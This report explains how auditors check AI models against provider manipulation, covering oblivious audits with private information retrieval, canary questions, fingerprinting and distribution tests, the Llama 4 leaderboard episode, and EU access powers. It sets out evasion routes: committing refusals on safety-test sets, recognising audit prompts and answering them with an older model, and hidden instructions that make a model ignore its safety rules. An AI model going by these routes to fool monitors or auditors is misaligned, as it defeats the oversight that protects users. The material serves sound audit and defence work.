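An AI product's consumer interface and its API can differ for innocent reasons. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI-generated product recommendations, found that the two differed in whether they displayed sources, which websites appeared and which types of source they combined in one response. An auditor therefore has to learn how the two normally differ before she can treat a difference as manipulation.

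### An audit inside a larger set

Godinot and colleagues, who derived the formula for the minimum number of altered answers, propose a way to use the official channel without revealing which answers count. They call the audit oblivious because the provider doesn't learn what the auditor reads. For the lender, it could run as follows:

1. The auditor and the lender agree on a large candidate set, say 2,000 loan applications. Either side can propose cases and ask for changes until the set looks representative.
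2. The lender runs its model on all 2,000 and stores the decisions in a table.
3. It sends the auditor a digest of the table. This is a commitment, so the lender can't change any decision later without her noticing.
4. The auditor picks 400 of the applications at random, including some canaries, for which she has independent evidence of the honest answer.
5. She reads those 400 decisions by private information retrieval, a method of reading an entry in a database without its owner learning which one.
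6. She computes the gap between the groups and compares the canaries with her evidence.

The lender can leave its model unchanged but has to run it on five times as many applications. The auditor should propose most of the candidates herself, since a provider that chooses them can pick a misleading sample.

### Reading an answer without revealing which one

To see how private information retrieval works, suppose the lender has a row of four decisions, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and the auditor wants to read the third. She could send a list with a 1 in the third place and zeros elsewhere, and the lender could multiply each decision by the matching number and add the results. The total would be the third decision, but the list would show the lender which decision she wanted, so she encrypts the list.

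In this toy version, all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. The auditor's secret number is 7. She multiplies each of the four public numbers by 7, adds a small random error (here 1, −1, 2 and 0), and then adds 50 to the result in the position she wants to read.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's decisions | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Public numbers | 12 | 45 | 83 | 31 |
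| Place the auditor wants | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Encrypted list she sends | 85 | 14 | 33 | 17 |

Before she asks anything, the lender adds up the public numbers wherever its decision is 1. The total is 12 + 83 + 31 = 126, and it sends her the last two digits, 26, which cryptographers call the hint. When her list arrives, the lender adds up her encrypted numbers in the same places, gets 85 + 33 + 17 = 135, and sends back 35. She multiplies the hint by her secret to get 182 and keeps the last two digits, 82. Subtracting 82 from 35 gives −47, and she adds 100 to get back to a two-digit number, 53. This is close to 50, so the third decision was an approval. A refusal would have given a result close to 0.

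The lender can't tell which of the four numbers contains the extra 50. In this example, it could find the secret number, 7, by trying every possibility, so real systems use much larger numbers and a long list of secret numbers. Without the small errors, the lender could calculate the secret directly.

Godinot and colleagues use the system from *VeriSimplePIR* (de Castro and Lee, 2024), in which the hint also commits the provider to its table. Finding a second table that matches the same hint would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The provider also supplies a proof that it knows a properly formed table behind the hint, and the auditor checks each reply against this proof.

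Without that check, the provider could corrupt one decision and, if the auditor complained, know that she had been reading it. In VeriSimplePIR, a reply passes the check only if it is exactly correct, whichever entry she wanted, so her complaint doesn't reveal which one it was. The two sides must then repeat the preparation before she can ask anything else. Godinot and colleagues describe the proof as optional, but an auditor who distrusts the provider should insist on it.

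### Time, data and the provider's secrets

Godinot and colleagues timed the retrieval on tables of different sizes. The second column shows how many yes-or-no answers each table could hold at one bit per answer.

| Size of table | Answers it could hold | Time per question | Data exchanged per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 KiB | 1 million | 1.1 milliseconds | 8 KiB |
| 128 MiB | 1 billion | 28 milliseconds | 290 KiB |
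| 1 GiB | 9 billion | 0.12 seconds | 855 KiB |
| 8 GiB | 69 billion | 3.6 seconds | 2.4 MiB |

Even with a million candidates, the auditor could read 400 answers in about half a second. These times exclude preparation, including the hint, which the auditor downloads once. The hint can be large. *One Server for the Price of Two*, which introduced the underlying system, SimplePIR, reports a 121 MB hint for a 1 GB database.

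Retrieval is therefore fast enough, but simple classifiers don't need it. The lender could send the auditor all 2,000 decisions in 250 bytes. It would then have to make the whole candidate set look fair, just as in the oblivious audit, and she would measure the gap more precisely. Godinot and colleagues hide her choice instead because a model may be a trade secret, and they want her to learn only as many answers as in an ordinary audit.

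Their claim that she learns nothing else seems too strong for this system. A real table has many rows, and the provider applies the encrypted list to every row. As de Castro and Lee describe the encryption, the provider's reply contains an encrypted version of a whole column, and the auditor can decrypt all of it. If the 2,000 decisions formed a table of 40 rows and 50 columns, she could read all of them with 50 questions. A provider that wants to limit her to 400 answers would need another safeguard.

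### Canaries and the factor q

Hiding the audit set doesn't expose altered answers by itself. For that, the auditor needs canaries. If the provider has altered m of the N candidate answers and she has k canaries, the spot-check formula gives her chance of catching it as

P(caught) = 1 − (1 − q × m/N)^k.

Here q is again the probability that the provider can't recognise a canary. In an ordinary audit, the size of the audit set replaces N. With 50 canaries, a provider that has altered 5% of its answers gets caught 92% of the time if q is 1, 87% if q is 0.8, and 40% if q is 0.2.

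Private retrieval doesn't guarantee a high q, because the provider sees every candidate before it answers. If the auditor got her evidence by covertly asking the public service the same question, the provider can search its logs for candidates that someone has already asked about and answer those honestly. An unusual case the auditor wrote may also stand out among real ones.

Most labelled data can't be used for canaries, because even an honest provider's model makes mistakes. On COMPAS, the reoffending dataset, the model that Godinot and colleagues audited was right only 67% of the time when they compared results by race. If the auditor used recorded outcomes as her 50 canaries, an honest provider's answers would differ from about a third of them.

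### The reported gains

Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect of hiding the audit set on three datasets: COMPAS, credit card default records, and HateDay, a collection of Twitter posts for detecting hate speech. They assume the provider wants to hide half of its demographic parity gap and, in the oblivious audit, wants an 80% chance of passing. The detection figures come from the formula above with q at 0.8, not from trials of actual audits.

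| Dataset and groups | Gap | Altered, ordinary audit | Altered, oblivious audit | Caught with 50 canaries, ordinary | Caught with 50 canaries, oblivious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 0.164 | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| COMPAS, gender | 0.148 | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 44.0% | 68.4% |
| Credit cards, gender | 0.028 | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20.2% | 36.4% |
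| HateDay, language | 0.008 | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The chance of catching the provider depends on the share of answers it alters. In the oblivious audit, the provider has to alter about four times as many answers, but the candidate set is twice as large as the audit set, so the altered share only doubles.

In HateDay, the gap is small and only 8% of the candidates belong to the smaller group, so the provider can hide the gap with very few changes. Even in the oblivious audit, the auditor would need about 5,250 canaries for a 95% chance of catching the provider. If both groups had the same number of candidates, 50 canaries would catch it roughly 15% of the time. Godinot and colleagues therefore recommend drawing a balanced sample.

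### Where the doubling comes from

To bring the gap down by a given amount, the provider has to alter a share of the answers equal to

reduction in the gap × smaller group's share of the cases.

The size of the candidate set does not appear in this expression because a larger set forces the provider to make more changes but gives it proportionally more answers to hide them among. The altered share in the table doubles because the calculation has the provider remove half of its gap in the ordinary audit and all of it in the oblivious one. A provider that removed its whole gap in an ordinary audit would run the same 90% risk. For COMPAS by race, multiplying the whole gap of 0.164 by the 947 candidates in the smaller group gives about 156, the number in the table. The same calculation reproduces the paper's other six comparisons, within the rounding of the published gaps.

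The calculation has the provider remove everything because of a theorem about how far it should go. The provider doesn't know which candidates the auditor will read, so it needs a safety margin in case her sample looks worse than the full set. According to the theorem, it passes with probability at least 1 − δ if the gap across the candidates is no more than

t − √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min),

where t is the tolerance and n_min is the size of the smaller group in the audit set. For COMPAS by race, t is 0.082 and the margin is 0.113, so the provider would need a gap below zero. Godinot and colleagues say that this happens in some of their settings, and that they then assume the provider removes its whole gap. By their formula, it happens in all seven.

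The theorem's condition is sufficient for the provider to pass, but not necessary. Its formula for the margin is cautious, and a provider can pass reliably with far fewer changes. In the COMPAS example, the audit set is a random half of the candidates, so the gap in the audit set typically differs from the gap across all candidates by about 0.02. A provider that wants an 80% chance of passing therefore needs to lower its gap to about 0.065, which takes around 94 changes. Fifty canaries would catch it about 75% of the time, compared with 68% in the ordinary audit and the 90% in the table. A 99% chance of passing takes about 122 changes, and the auditor would then catch the provider about 83% of the time. Even an unlimited number of candidates would raise the 75% only to 77%.

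Hiding the audit set helps more when the provider is only slightly over the limit. Suppose the lender has a gap of 0.06 and a tolerance of 0.05, with equal groups. In an ordinary audit of 400 applications, it can alter 2 decisions and be sure to pass. In an oblivious audit with 2,000 candidates, lowering the overall gap to 0.05 takes 10 changes, the same share, but the lender then passes only about half the time because the gap in the auditor's sample may be larger. To improve its odds, it can remove the whole gap with 60 changes, or 3% of the answers. Fifty canaries with q at 0.8 would then catch it 70% of the time, compared with 18% for 10 changes.

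But the same randomness affects honest providers. Even if the lender's gap across the 2,000 candidates were zero, a random audit set of 400 would show a gap above 0.05 about a quarter of the time. The auditor would have to read more answers to avoid failing fair lenders, and the dishonest lender would then need a smaller margin.

### Answering the whole set falsely

The digest fixes the provider's answers to the candidates but doesn't show which model produced them. A lender can run a fairer model on all 2,000 applications, commit to the results, and keep using its old model for customers. The retrieval would look normal. Only the canaries could reveal the difference, and only if the auditor had obtained them from the service that customers use.

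Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that a provider can still manipulate the whole candidate set. They suggest the auditor could ask for the answers in stages, starting with the smaller group. Once those answers can no longer be changed, the provider can narrow the gap only by altering the larger group's answers, which takes more changes. But a provider that expects this will alter the smaller group's answers in the first stage.

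The auditor could also require the provider to commit to the model before anyone chooses the candidates, and to prove that this model produced the table. The provider could then neither alter the answers nor build a model around the candidates. But with those guarantees, hiding her choice would add little beyond limiting what she learns.

The retrieval also works for text, and Godinot and colleagues expect their analysis to extend to any measure where the effect of changing a single answer can be calculated. Their text example, HateDay, used a yes-or-no classifier rather than a model that generates text. For a large language model, most of the computation would go into generating answers to the whole candidate set, and canaries would work only for questions the model answers consistently.

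In a safety test, the candidate set reveals what the auditor is looking for. If it contains 2,000 harmful requests, the provider can commit to 2,000 refusals. The auditor's best evidence would be a harmful answer that an ordinary account received to one of the same requests. If the users' model complies with 3% of these requests, 50 canaries with q at 0.8 would include at least one such answer about 70% of the time, as long as the model gives it consistently.

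### Encrypted inference

With encrypted inference, the auditor doesn't need to show the provider any candidates. She encrypts her question, the provider runs its model on the encrypted data, and she decrypts the result, so the provider never sees the question or the answer. The technique extends the arithmetic in the retrieval example to a whole neural network, which requires heavy computation in every layer instead of one light multiplication of the table by the encrypted list. The provider also has to replace some of the model's functions with approximations that work on encrypted numbers, so the audited model may not behave exactly like the one users get.

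Encrypted inference is still very slow for language models. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran one pass through an 8-billion-parameter model in 366 seconds, using an H100 chip and a 128-token input. An earlier method took 1,652 seconds on the same task. If one pass is enough to answer a yes-or-no question, 400 such questions would take about 41 hours on one chip, which is slow but possible for an important audit.

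Longer answers are much harder, because the model has to choose each token and feed it back in without decrypting it. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) describes a system that does this on the provider's side. It takes 544 seconds per token for GPT-2 small, so a 100-token answer would take about 15 hours.

Encryption hides the content of the auditor's questions, but not that they come from her. If ordinary customers send their questions unencrypted, the provider can run a fairer or safer model on every encrypted question. Fan and colleagues assume that whoever runs the server may try to learn the question but will follow the protocol, which an auditor can't assume of a provider she suspects. She would need proof that the provider answered her encrypted question with the model it had committed to, and Godinot and colleagues expect such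 verification to make the method even slower.

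## Checking after the audit that users get the same model

Even an honest audit stops describing what users get once the provider replaces the audited model. Auditors can't simply forbid replacements, because providers update their models to fix faults, block new kinds of abuse and cut costs. Models can also change without the provider intending it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Grok, the chatbot on X, which ran with altered system prompts (hidden instructions that precede the user's question) three times in 2025 because of bad updates or rogue employees. Faults in Anthropic's infrastructure the same year went unnoticed for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to its Claude Sonnet 4 model.

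Contradictory signed answers or a report from attested hardware can reveal a change of model, but both need the provider's cooperation. Without it, the auditor has to compare the answers users get now with those of the audited model.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model that anyone can download. In the launch announcement, which the software developer Willison reproduces in *llama 4*, Meta advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version", not to the model Meta released.

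LMArena responded to questions by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version consistently wrote longer answers and used more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that LMArena was changing its own policies. It then tested the released version, which ranked below several older competitors, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put the released version in 32nd place.

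Meta replied that it experiments with many versions, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's favour that LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". But nothing there told readers that the score did not apply to the model they could download. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

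This case is closer than any of those at the start of this report to a provider giving testers one AI model and users another, although a leaderboard isn't an audit and Meta partly disclosed what it had done. LMArena could test the model users got because Meta had published it for anyone to run. If that model had been available only through Meta's own service, outsiders could only have compared answers.

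### Fingerprints

Fingerprinting is the basic method for comparing models by their answers. The auditor chooses some questions, records the audited model's answers, and later puts the same questions to the service that users get. Godinot divides every such method into three parts, a scheme also set out in *Queries, Representation & Detection* (2024):

1. **Query sampling** is the choice of questions. They can be random cases, cases altered to fool the model, cases the model gets wrong, or many variations on a few cases.
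2. **Representation** is the form in which the auditor stores the answers. She can keep them as they are, or record how similar the answers to different questions are to each other.
3. **Detection** is the rule for deciding whether two records match. It is usually a limit on the distance between them, or a classifier trained to compare them.

In Godinot's own simple baseline, the auditor asks only about cases that the audited model got wrong and checks whether the current model makes the same mistakes. He named it after the first line of *Anna Karenina*, which says that all happy families are alike but each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Good models give mostly the same correct answers, so the auditor has to tell them apart by their mistakes.

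Suppose two models disagree on a share s of all cases, the audited model is wrong on a share e, and the current one on a share e′. A random question exposes the change with probability s. Godinot proves that a question the audited model got wrong exposes it with probability of at least (s − e′)/e. For a model that answers only yes or no, the exact probability is

(s + e − e′) / 2e.

If the lender's audited model gets 12% of cases wrong, and its replacement is equally accurate but decides 5% of cases differently, the replacement will differ on 0.05/0.24, or 21%, of the cases the audited model got wrong. The auditor needs 13 questions drawn from those cases for a 95% chance of noticing the change, compared with 59 random ones. She must know the correct answers to find the mistakes, and the provider must not recognise the questions, or it could repeat the old mistakes on purpose.

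Godinot compared this baseline with published fingerprints for image classifiers. Researchers developed most of these methods to catch stolen models, so he measured how many copies each one detected with its threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of unrelated models. The baseline matched the best published methods on two datasets and beat them on a third. With 100 questions, it detected every copy that was unmodified, compressed or fine-tuned (trained a little further), and 91% of those with some weights removed. It did less well when the thief had trained a new model on the original's answers, detecting 46% of copies when those answers were plain labels. Most methods stopped improving after 50 to 100 questions.

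Godinot thinks the benchmarks are too easy to show any advantage of the more complicated methods. Auditors also have different needs from owners of stolen models. A fingerprint that matches a compressed copy to the original is useful in a theft case, but an auditor who relied on it would miss the compression. She can set a stricter threshold, but she has to tune it by simulating the changes she expects. Godinot warns that this doesn't guarantee she will detect changes that nobody anticipated.

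### Comparing distributions of answers

Because language models usually answer partly at random, the auditor has to compare how often the two services give each kind of answer. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a standard statistical test:

1. The auditor chooses about 25 prompts.
2. She collects about ten answers to each prompt from a trusted reference and ten from the service she is checking.
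3. She measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character.
4. She computes the distance between the two sources:

distance = average similarity within the reference + average similarity within the service − 2 × average similarity between them.

For example, suppose the reference model recommends a candidate for interview 90% of the time and the service does so 70% of the time. Two reference answers agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and two service answers agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A reference answer and a service answer agree with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. The distance is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. It would be zero if the two sources gave the same distribution.

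A small sample will show some distance even between identical models. To allow for this, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sources many times and count how often the shuffled data give a distance at least as large as the real one.

In simulations with 250 answers from each source and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that were compressed or watermarked (altered so that their text carries a hidden statistical mark). It detected a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers much less often. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through the training data, even when the model had been trained on computer code and the test used Wikipedia text. Many services return plain text, so the test often has to compare characters instead of tokens, which lowered its detection rates. When comparing characters, it still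 always detected a completely different model, except within the Llama family, where detection fell to about 75% for some pairs.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies, all offering Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar per test. A service failed only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions of Meta's model, and eleven did. Perplexity's services failed every test, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo is. Together AI's services passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI.

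### A test with one question per prompt

A provider might notice an account that sends each prompt ten times. The test that Zhu, Ye and colleagues propose in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* needs only one answer per prompt. The auditor runs her own copy of the genuine model and follows these steps:

1. She sends 100 prompts from real chat logs to the service, once each.
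2. She generates 100 answers to each prompt with her own copy.
3. She scores every answer by how predictable its tokens are to the genuine model. For each token, she finds its place in the model's list of likely next tokens, takes the logarithm of that place and averages the results.
4. She finds where the service's answer ranks among her own 100 answers to the same prompt.

If the service runs the genuine model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Over 100 prompts, about ten answers should fall in each tenth. If too many fall at one end, the service probably isn't running the genuine model.

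Zhu and colleagues compared this rank test with Gao and colleagues' distance test, giving each test 100 answers from the service. They assumed that the provider answers some share of requests with a compressed model, and they averaged the detection rate over all shares from 0% to 100%.

| Model | 4-bit, rank test | 4-bit, distance test | 8-bit, rank test | 8-bit, distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
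| Gemma-2-9B | 39% | 21% | 5% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% | 63% | 13% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 59% | 50% | 5% | 9% |

Both tests were set to a 5% false-alarm rate, so a detection rate of 5% is no better than chance. Neither could reliably detect 8-bit compression. The rank test was much better at detecting hidden instructions that made the model ignore its safety rules, with average detection rates of 86% to 90%.

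On commercial services, the rank test flagged Llama models served by Nebius and Novita as different in at least 96% of trials. It flagged a Mistral model served by Hugging Face in only 19% of trials, whereas the distance test flagged that model every time because a single space was missing at the start of each answer. When the researchers put the space back, the distance test's rate fell to 21%. An auditor should look for trivial causes like this before accusing a provider.

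### Substitutions that escape detection

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues found that the distance test detected compressed versions of the smaller models they tested less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5% of the time. These rates are far below those of Gao and colleagues, though Gao's median also covers watermarking. An auditor should therefore measure the test's detection rate on her own prompts before relying on it.

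Cai and colleagues also found that the outputs of two unaltered copies of the same model can differ quite a lot, even when one runs on a reputable service such as Together's, because providers run the model with different software. If the auditor loosens her threshold to allow for this, she will miss more cases of light compression.

Mixing the two models weakens the evidence further. In the interview example, if the provider sent only 10% of requests to the substitute, the responses would recommend the candidate 88% of the time instead of 90%. The distance depends on the square of the difference between the two rates, so it would fall a hundredfold, from 0.08 under full substitution to 0.0008.

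Later work has made progress on both problems. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) treat every legitimate way of serving a model as honest and test whether a service differs from all of them. They look at the tails of the likelihood distribution, which makes sense against mixing because a few very unlikely answers can stand out even when the average hardly moves. They report detecting a 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, which cost cents, and a few minutes on a graphics processor. The test also met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 ordinary honest services they tried. These results cover two model families.

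A provider that knows the test could still evade it by sending only the most revealing prompts to the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues have not tried their method against such a provider. Any of these tests can also miss a difference that appears only in certain conversations. If a provider adds a hidden instruction that takes effect only when a user submits a CV, prompts about Wikipedia articles will not reveal it. The auditor's prompts therefore need to include the kind of request she audited.

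### Where the reference answers come from

All these comparisons depend on a trusted reference.

| Test | Reference it needs | Answers from the service per check |
|---|---|---|
| Distance test | The public model, or answers recorded earlier | 200 to 250 |
| Rank test | A copy of the model that the auditor can run | 100 |
| Likelihood tails | A copy of the model that can score answers | A few hundred |
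| Border inputs (described below) | Answers recorded earlier from the same service | 15, of one word each |

For models that only their owner can run, some researchers use the owner's official service as the reference. *KBF* does this to check resellers, using the limits of what a model knows as its fingerprint. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller a meaningful amount of money, and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a service with itself. With so few comparisons, a method with a false-alarm rate of 17% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none. More importantly, this approach can't detect manipulation by the model's owner, because the owner controls the reference.

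To audit the owner, the auditor has to collect the reference answers during the audit, through the same channel as the audit answers. She can then compare them with what ordinary accounts receive, immediately and in later months. If she has no copy of the model, she can only repeat prompts that she sent during the audit, which the provider has already seen. She should therefore collect enough prompts and answers to use each prompt for only one later check, which means 52 sets for a year of weekly checks. At the highest price that Gao and colleagues paid for a single test, $0.93, recording the references and running all the checks would cost about $97. But a provider that stored every prompt from the audit could still recognise them. An auditor with her own copy of the model can avoid this by writing new prompts for every check.

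### Monitoring for a few dollars a year

Even at these prices, hourly checks would cost thousands of dollars a year. Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper way to detect changes. With random sampling off, a language model chooses its highest-scoring token, and a small change to the model rarely alters that choice. But on some prompts, which the researchers call border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied. Rounding makes the model choose sometimes one and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change to its weights can break the tie, so that one of them stops appearing. The researchers prove that as the randomness approaches zero, border inputs become ever more sensitive to small changes, while ordinary prompts become useless for detecting them.

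To find border inputs, the auditor sends the service many very short random prompts, three times each, and keeps five whose answers did not always start with the same word. She then sends each of these prompts 50 times to record its normal mix of answers. At every later check, she sends each prompt three times and compares the answers with that mix.

If two words are equally likely, three answers to the same prompt will all match by chance a quarter of the time, so a single prompt is weak evidence of a change. This will happen by chance on all five prompts in only about one in a thousand checks. An auditor who checks every hour would still see about nine false alarms a year, so she should wait for a change to persist before acting on it.

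Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on models they had altered slightly. When given one altered and one unaltered model, it ranked the altered one as more suspicious about 90% of the time. At the prices OpenAI charges for GPT-4.1, a year of hourly checks would cost $2.20. Among competing methods that also use only the service's answers, the best was a version of Gao and colleagues' test, which cost $67 to do almost as well. An earlier project that ran standard benchmarks on five services every day stopped after 40 days because it cost too much.

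They then monitored 53 commercial services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes, on 29 January, when the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The causes of the other seven remain unconfirmed.

Chauvin and colleagues could not find border inputs for about a fifth of the 131 services they searched, and some services hide the reasoning text that the method would need to read. Many services also seem to handle requests with randomness set to zero differently, so the auditor may be monitoring something that ordinary users never get. A dishonest provider could easily recognise five odd prompts that arrive every hour and answer them with the old model. Border inputs are therefore best for detecting changes that a provider makes openly, carelessly or by accident.

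Monitoring also doesn't remove the larger expense of auditing each new version. Eight changes among 53 services in 23 days is a rate of about 2.4 changes per service per year, although these were mostly cheap services and the period was short. If each change required a new audit with 5,000 labelled photographs, at the $15,000 estimated earlier, re-auditing one service for a year would cost about $36,000, compared with only a few dollars for monitoring.

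### Separating permitted updates from breaches

An alarm shows that answers have changed but not why. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes swapping one model for another from changing a service while its provider still considers the model the same. New software can alter a model's answers, and a provider that installed it may sincerely deny having replaced the model.

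The auditor should first compare the date of the alarm with the provider's public version log. If the log lists an update, the provider has disclosed the change, and the auditor only has to check whether the new version still passes the audit. If it doesn't, the provider has to explain the alarm. The cause may be innocent, such as a fault or a missing space, so the auditor should repeat the test before drawing conclusions.

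As with recomputation, the auditor should agree in advance with the provider on which versions count as the audited model, and her audit should cover each of them. For example, if the agreement allows 8-bit numbers, the provider can serve an 8-bit version without breaking it.

A statistical difference is also a poor guide to how much a change matters to users. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy on coding tasks differed. Godinot similarly argues that in audits generally, only changes that affect the audited measure need to concern the auditor.

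The auditor can bound how far an update has moved the demographic parity gap without a full new audit. If the update changes a share a of decisions in group A and a share b in group B, the gap can move by at most a + b. Suppose she runs both versions of the lender's model on 300 random cases from each group and no decision changes. She can then be more than 99% confident that the gap has moved by less than 0.02, because a larger move would leave all 600 decisions unchanged at most 0.24% of the time. She has to draw the cases at random from the lender's applicants, because the known mistakes that make good fingerprints don't represent applicants in general. If the audited gap was 0.01 and the tolerance is 0.05, she can keep the audit result. If the audited gap was 0.04, the gap could now be as high as 0.06, so she would need more cases or a new audit.

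## What auditors can legally require of providers

Every method described so far at some point requires the provider to do something it may not want to do. A lender has no commercial reason to publish a commitment to its model, sign its refusals or use days of computing time on proofs. Labelled data and covert questions need less cooperation, but an auditor who finds a contradiction still needs someone with the power to make the lender explain it. How well the methods work in practice therefore depends on what she can legally demand and what a provider stands to lose by deceiving her.

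### How much access to ask for

Le Merrer and Tredan arrange the options on a scale from black to white, starting with the black-box audit, moving through knowledge of the type of model, the training data or both, and ending with possession of the weights. Each step makes the auditor's questions more informative but, as the first section explained, gives the provider more to falsify. It also ties her methods to one model, and platforms change their models so fast that she may lack the resources to keep up. Le Merrer and Tredan therefore recommend assumptions that are "as dark as possible", with legal procedures for checking the rest.

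By this standard, many audits that researchers call black-box are already grey-box. They often assume, without saying so, that the audit questions come from the same distribution as the model's training data.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need to do more than question a model, because without extra assumptions no finite number of questions can guarantee anything about it. The paper calls for white-box access, which would let auditors inspect the model's weights and internal computations and train it further. It also calls for "outside-the-box" access to source code, training data, documentation and the provider's own test results.

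For example, a language model may tell users what they want to hear about politics. An auditor who can only ask it questions has to collect conversations and look for flattery. With access to the internals, she can test whether the model's activations reveal if the user is conservative or liberal. If they don't, she has much stronger evidence that the model won't adapt its answers to the user's politics. Further training can also bring back harmful abilities that the provider has only suppressed.

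In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), mathbabe, a practising auditor, argues that an audit should establish whether a system treats people badly, and that finding out why is the engineers' job. She tests systems on all the historical data she can get, which shows how they treated real people without her having to guess which inputs matter. This is a good answer to the complaint that black-box auditors miss unusual cases, at least for decisions that leave complete records. But she gets the records from the companies, or from regulators who insist on having them, and a company can doctor a sample. Her method therefore requires a legal right to the full records, though not access to the model's internals.

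Black-box audit results are guaranteed to reflect how an AI system behaves in practice only if the provider is honest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, goes too far when it describes the results as "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice".

Casper and colleagues mainly want to find faults that ordinary questions don't reveal, while Le Merrer and Tredan want to avoid being deceived. An auditor who obtains the weights and runs them herself doesn't have to trust the provider's answers, but she still has to assume that users get a model with those weights. Her legal powers should focus on checking this assumption.

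### The provider's case for secrecy

Providers have legitimate reasons to resist giving auditors access. A model's weights can be worth a lot of money, and anyone who steals them can remove the safety training. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) list ways a remote audit could cause a leak, such as an evaluator storing a password carelessly or a foreign intelligence service breaking into the evaluator's systems. They would prefer on-site audits but expect governments to resist admitting foreign inspectors, since AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

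Casper and colleagues reply that other industries have solved similar problems. Auditors can work in a secure room at the provider's offices, or run their tests through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights. Financial auditors already work under confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rival companies regularly try to hire them. They suspect that providers also resist deeper access because it could expose poor performance or careless risk management.

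Some safeguards for the provider make manipulation easier. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* proposes that the auditor write her test on mock data and submit the code to the provider, which runs it on the real system if it approves. The provider learns nothing about other parties' data, and the auditor learns only the result. This would work well with an honest provider, but a dishonest one would see every test in advance, could reject the awkward ones, and would choose which records to load. The hardware protection described earlier keeps the weights secret without giving the provider this much control.

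### What inspection can and cannot reveal

Access to the weights would let an auditor test the model as often as she liked, without the provider seeing her questions or changing the answers. But she couldn't tell how the model treats women just by reading its millions of weights. Tlaie and Farrell suggest checking a hash of the submitted model, so that nobody can swap in a "sanitized model" before the test. This confirms that she tested the model the provider submitted, but the provider may use a different one.

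An auditor would learn much more by inspecting the whole service. If she can read the source code, she may find a rule that sends her account to a different model, or a postcode filter that runs after the model has decided. If she can see the servers that answer users, she can compare the weights there with her copy. She can also check directly whether the model is the type the provider declared, instead of searching for answers that contradict the declaration.

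Deeper access doesn't stop the provider from replacing the model after the auditor leaves. The auditor also still needs fresh questions, since the provider may have trained the deployed model on questions it knew in advance. Casper and colleagues call deeper access "necessary but not sufficient", because badly designed incentives can also spoil an audit.

### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

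The clearest new powers are in the EU's AI Act, and they cover general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. *Article 92* allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model when the provider's written information is not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate risks on a European scale. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations, but journalists and consumer groups have no right to conduct them.

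*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out what the European Commission can ask providers for, including source code, weights, access to the servers that host the model, and the ability to change the system's state during a test. Access can extend to everything the provider's own employees can reach. The table compares these powers with what each method in the earlier sections needs.

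| Method | What the auditor needs | Nearest power of the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Signed answers | A signature on every answer, including those to users | It defines how a provider sends it data through an API, which could include signatures, but this doesn't cover users' answers |
| Proof that the committed model answered | A provider that runs the proof system | It can demand the weights and re-run the answers itself |
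| Labelled data | Answers before the provider has time to label the questions | It can set minimum speeds for the connection |
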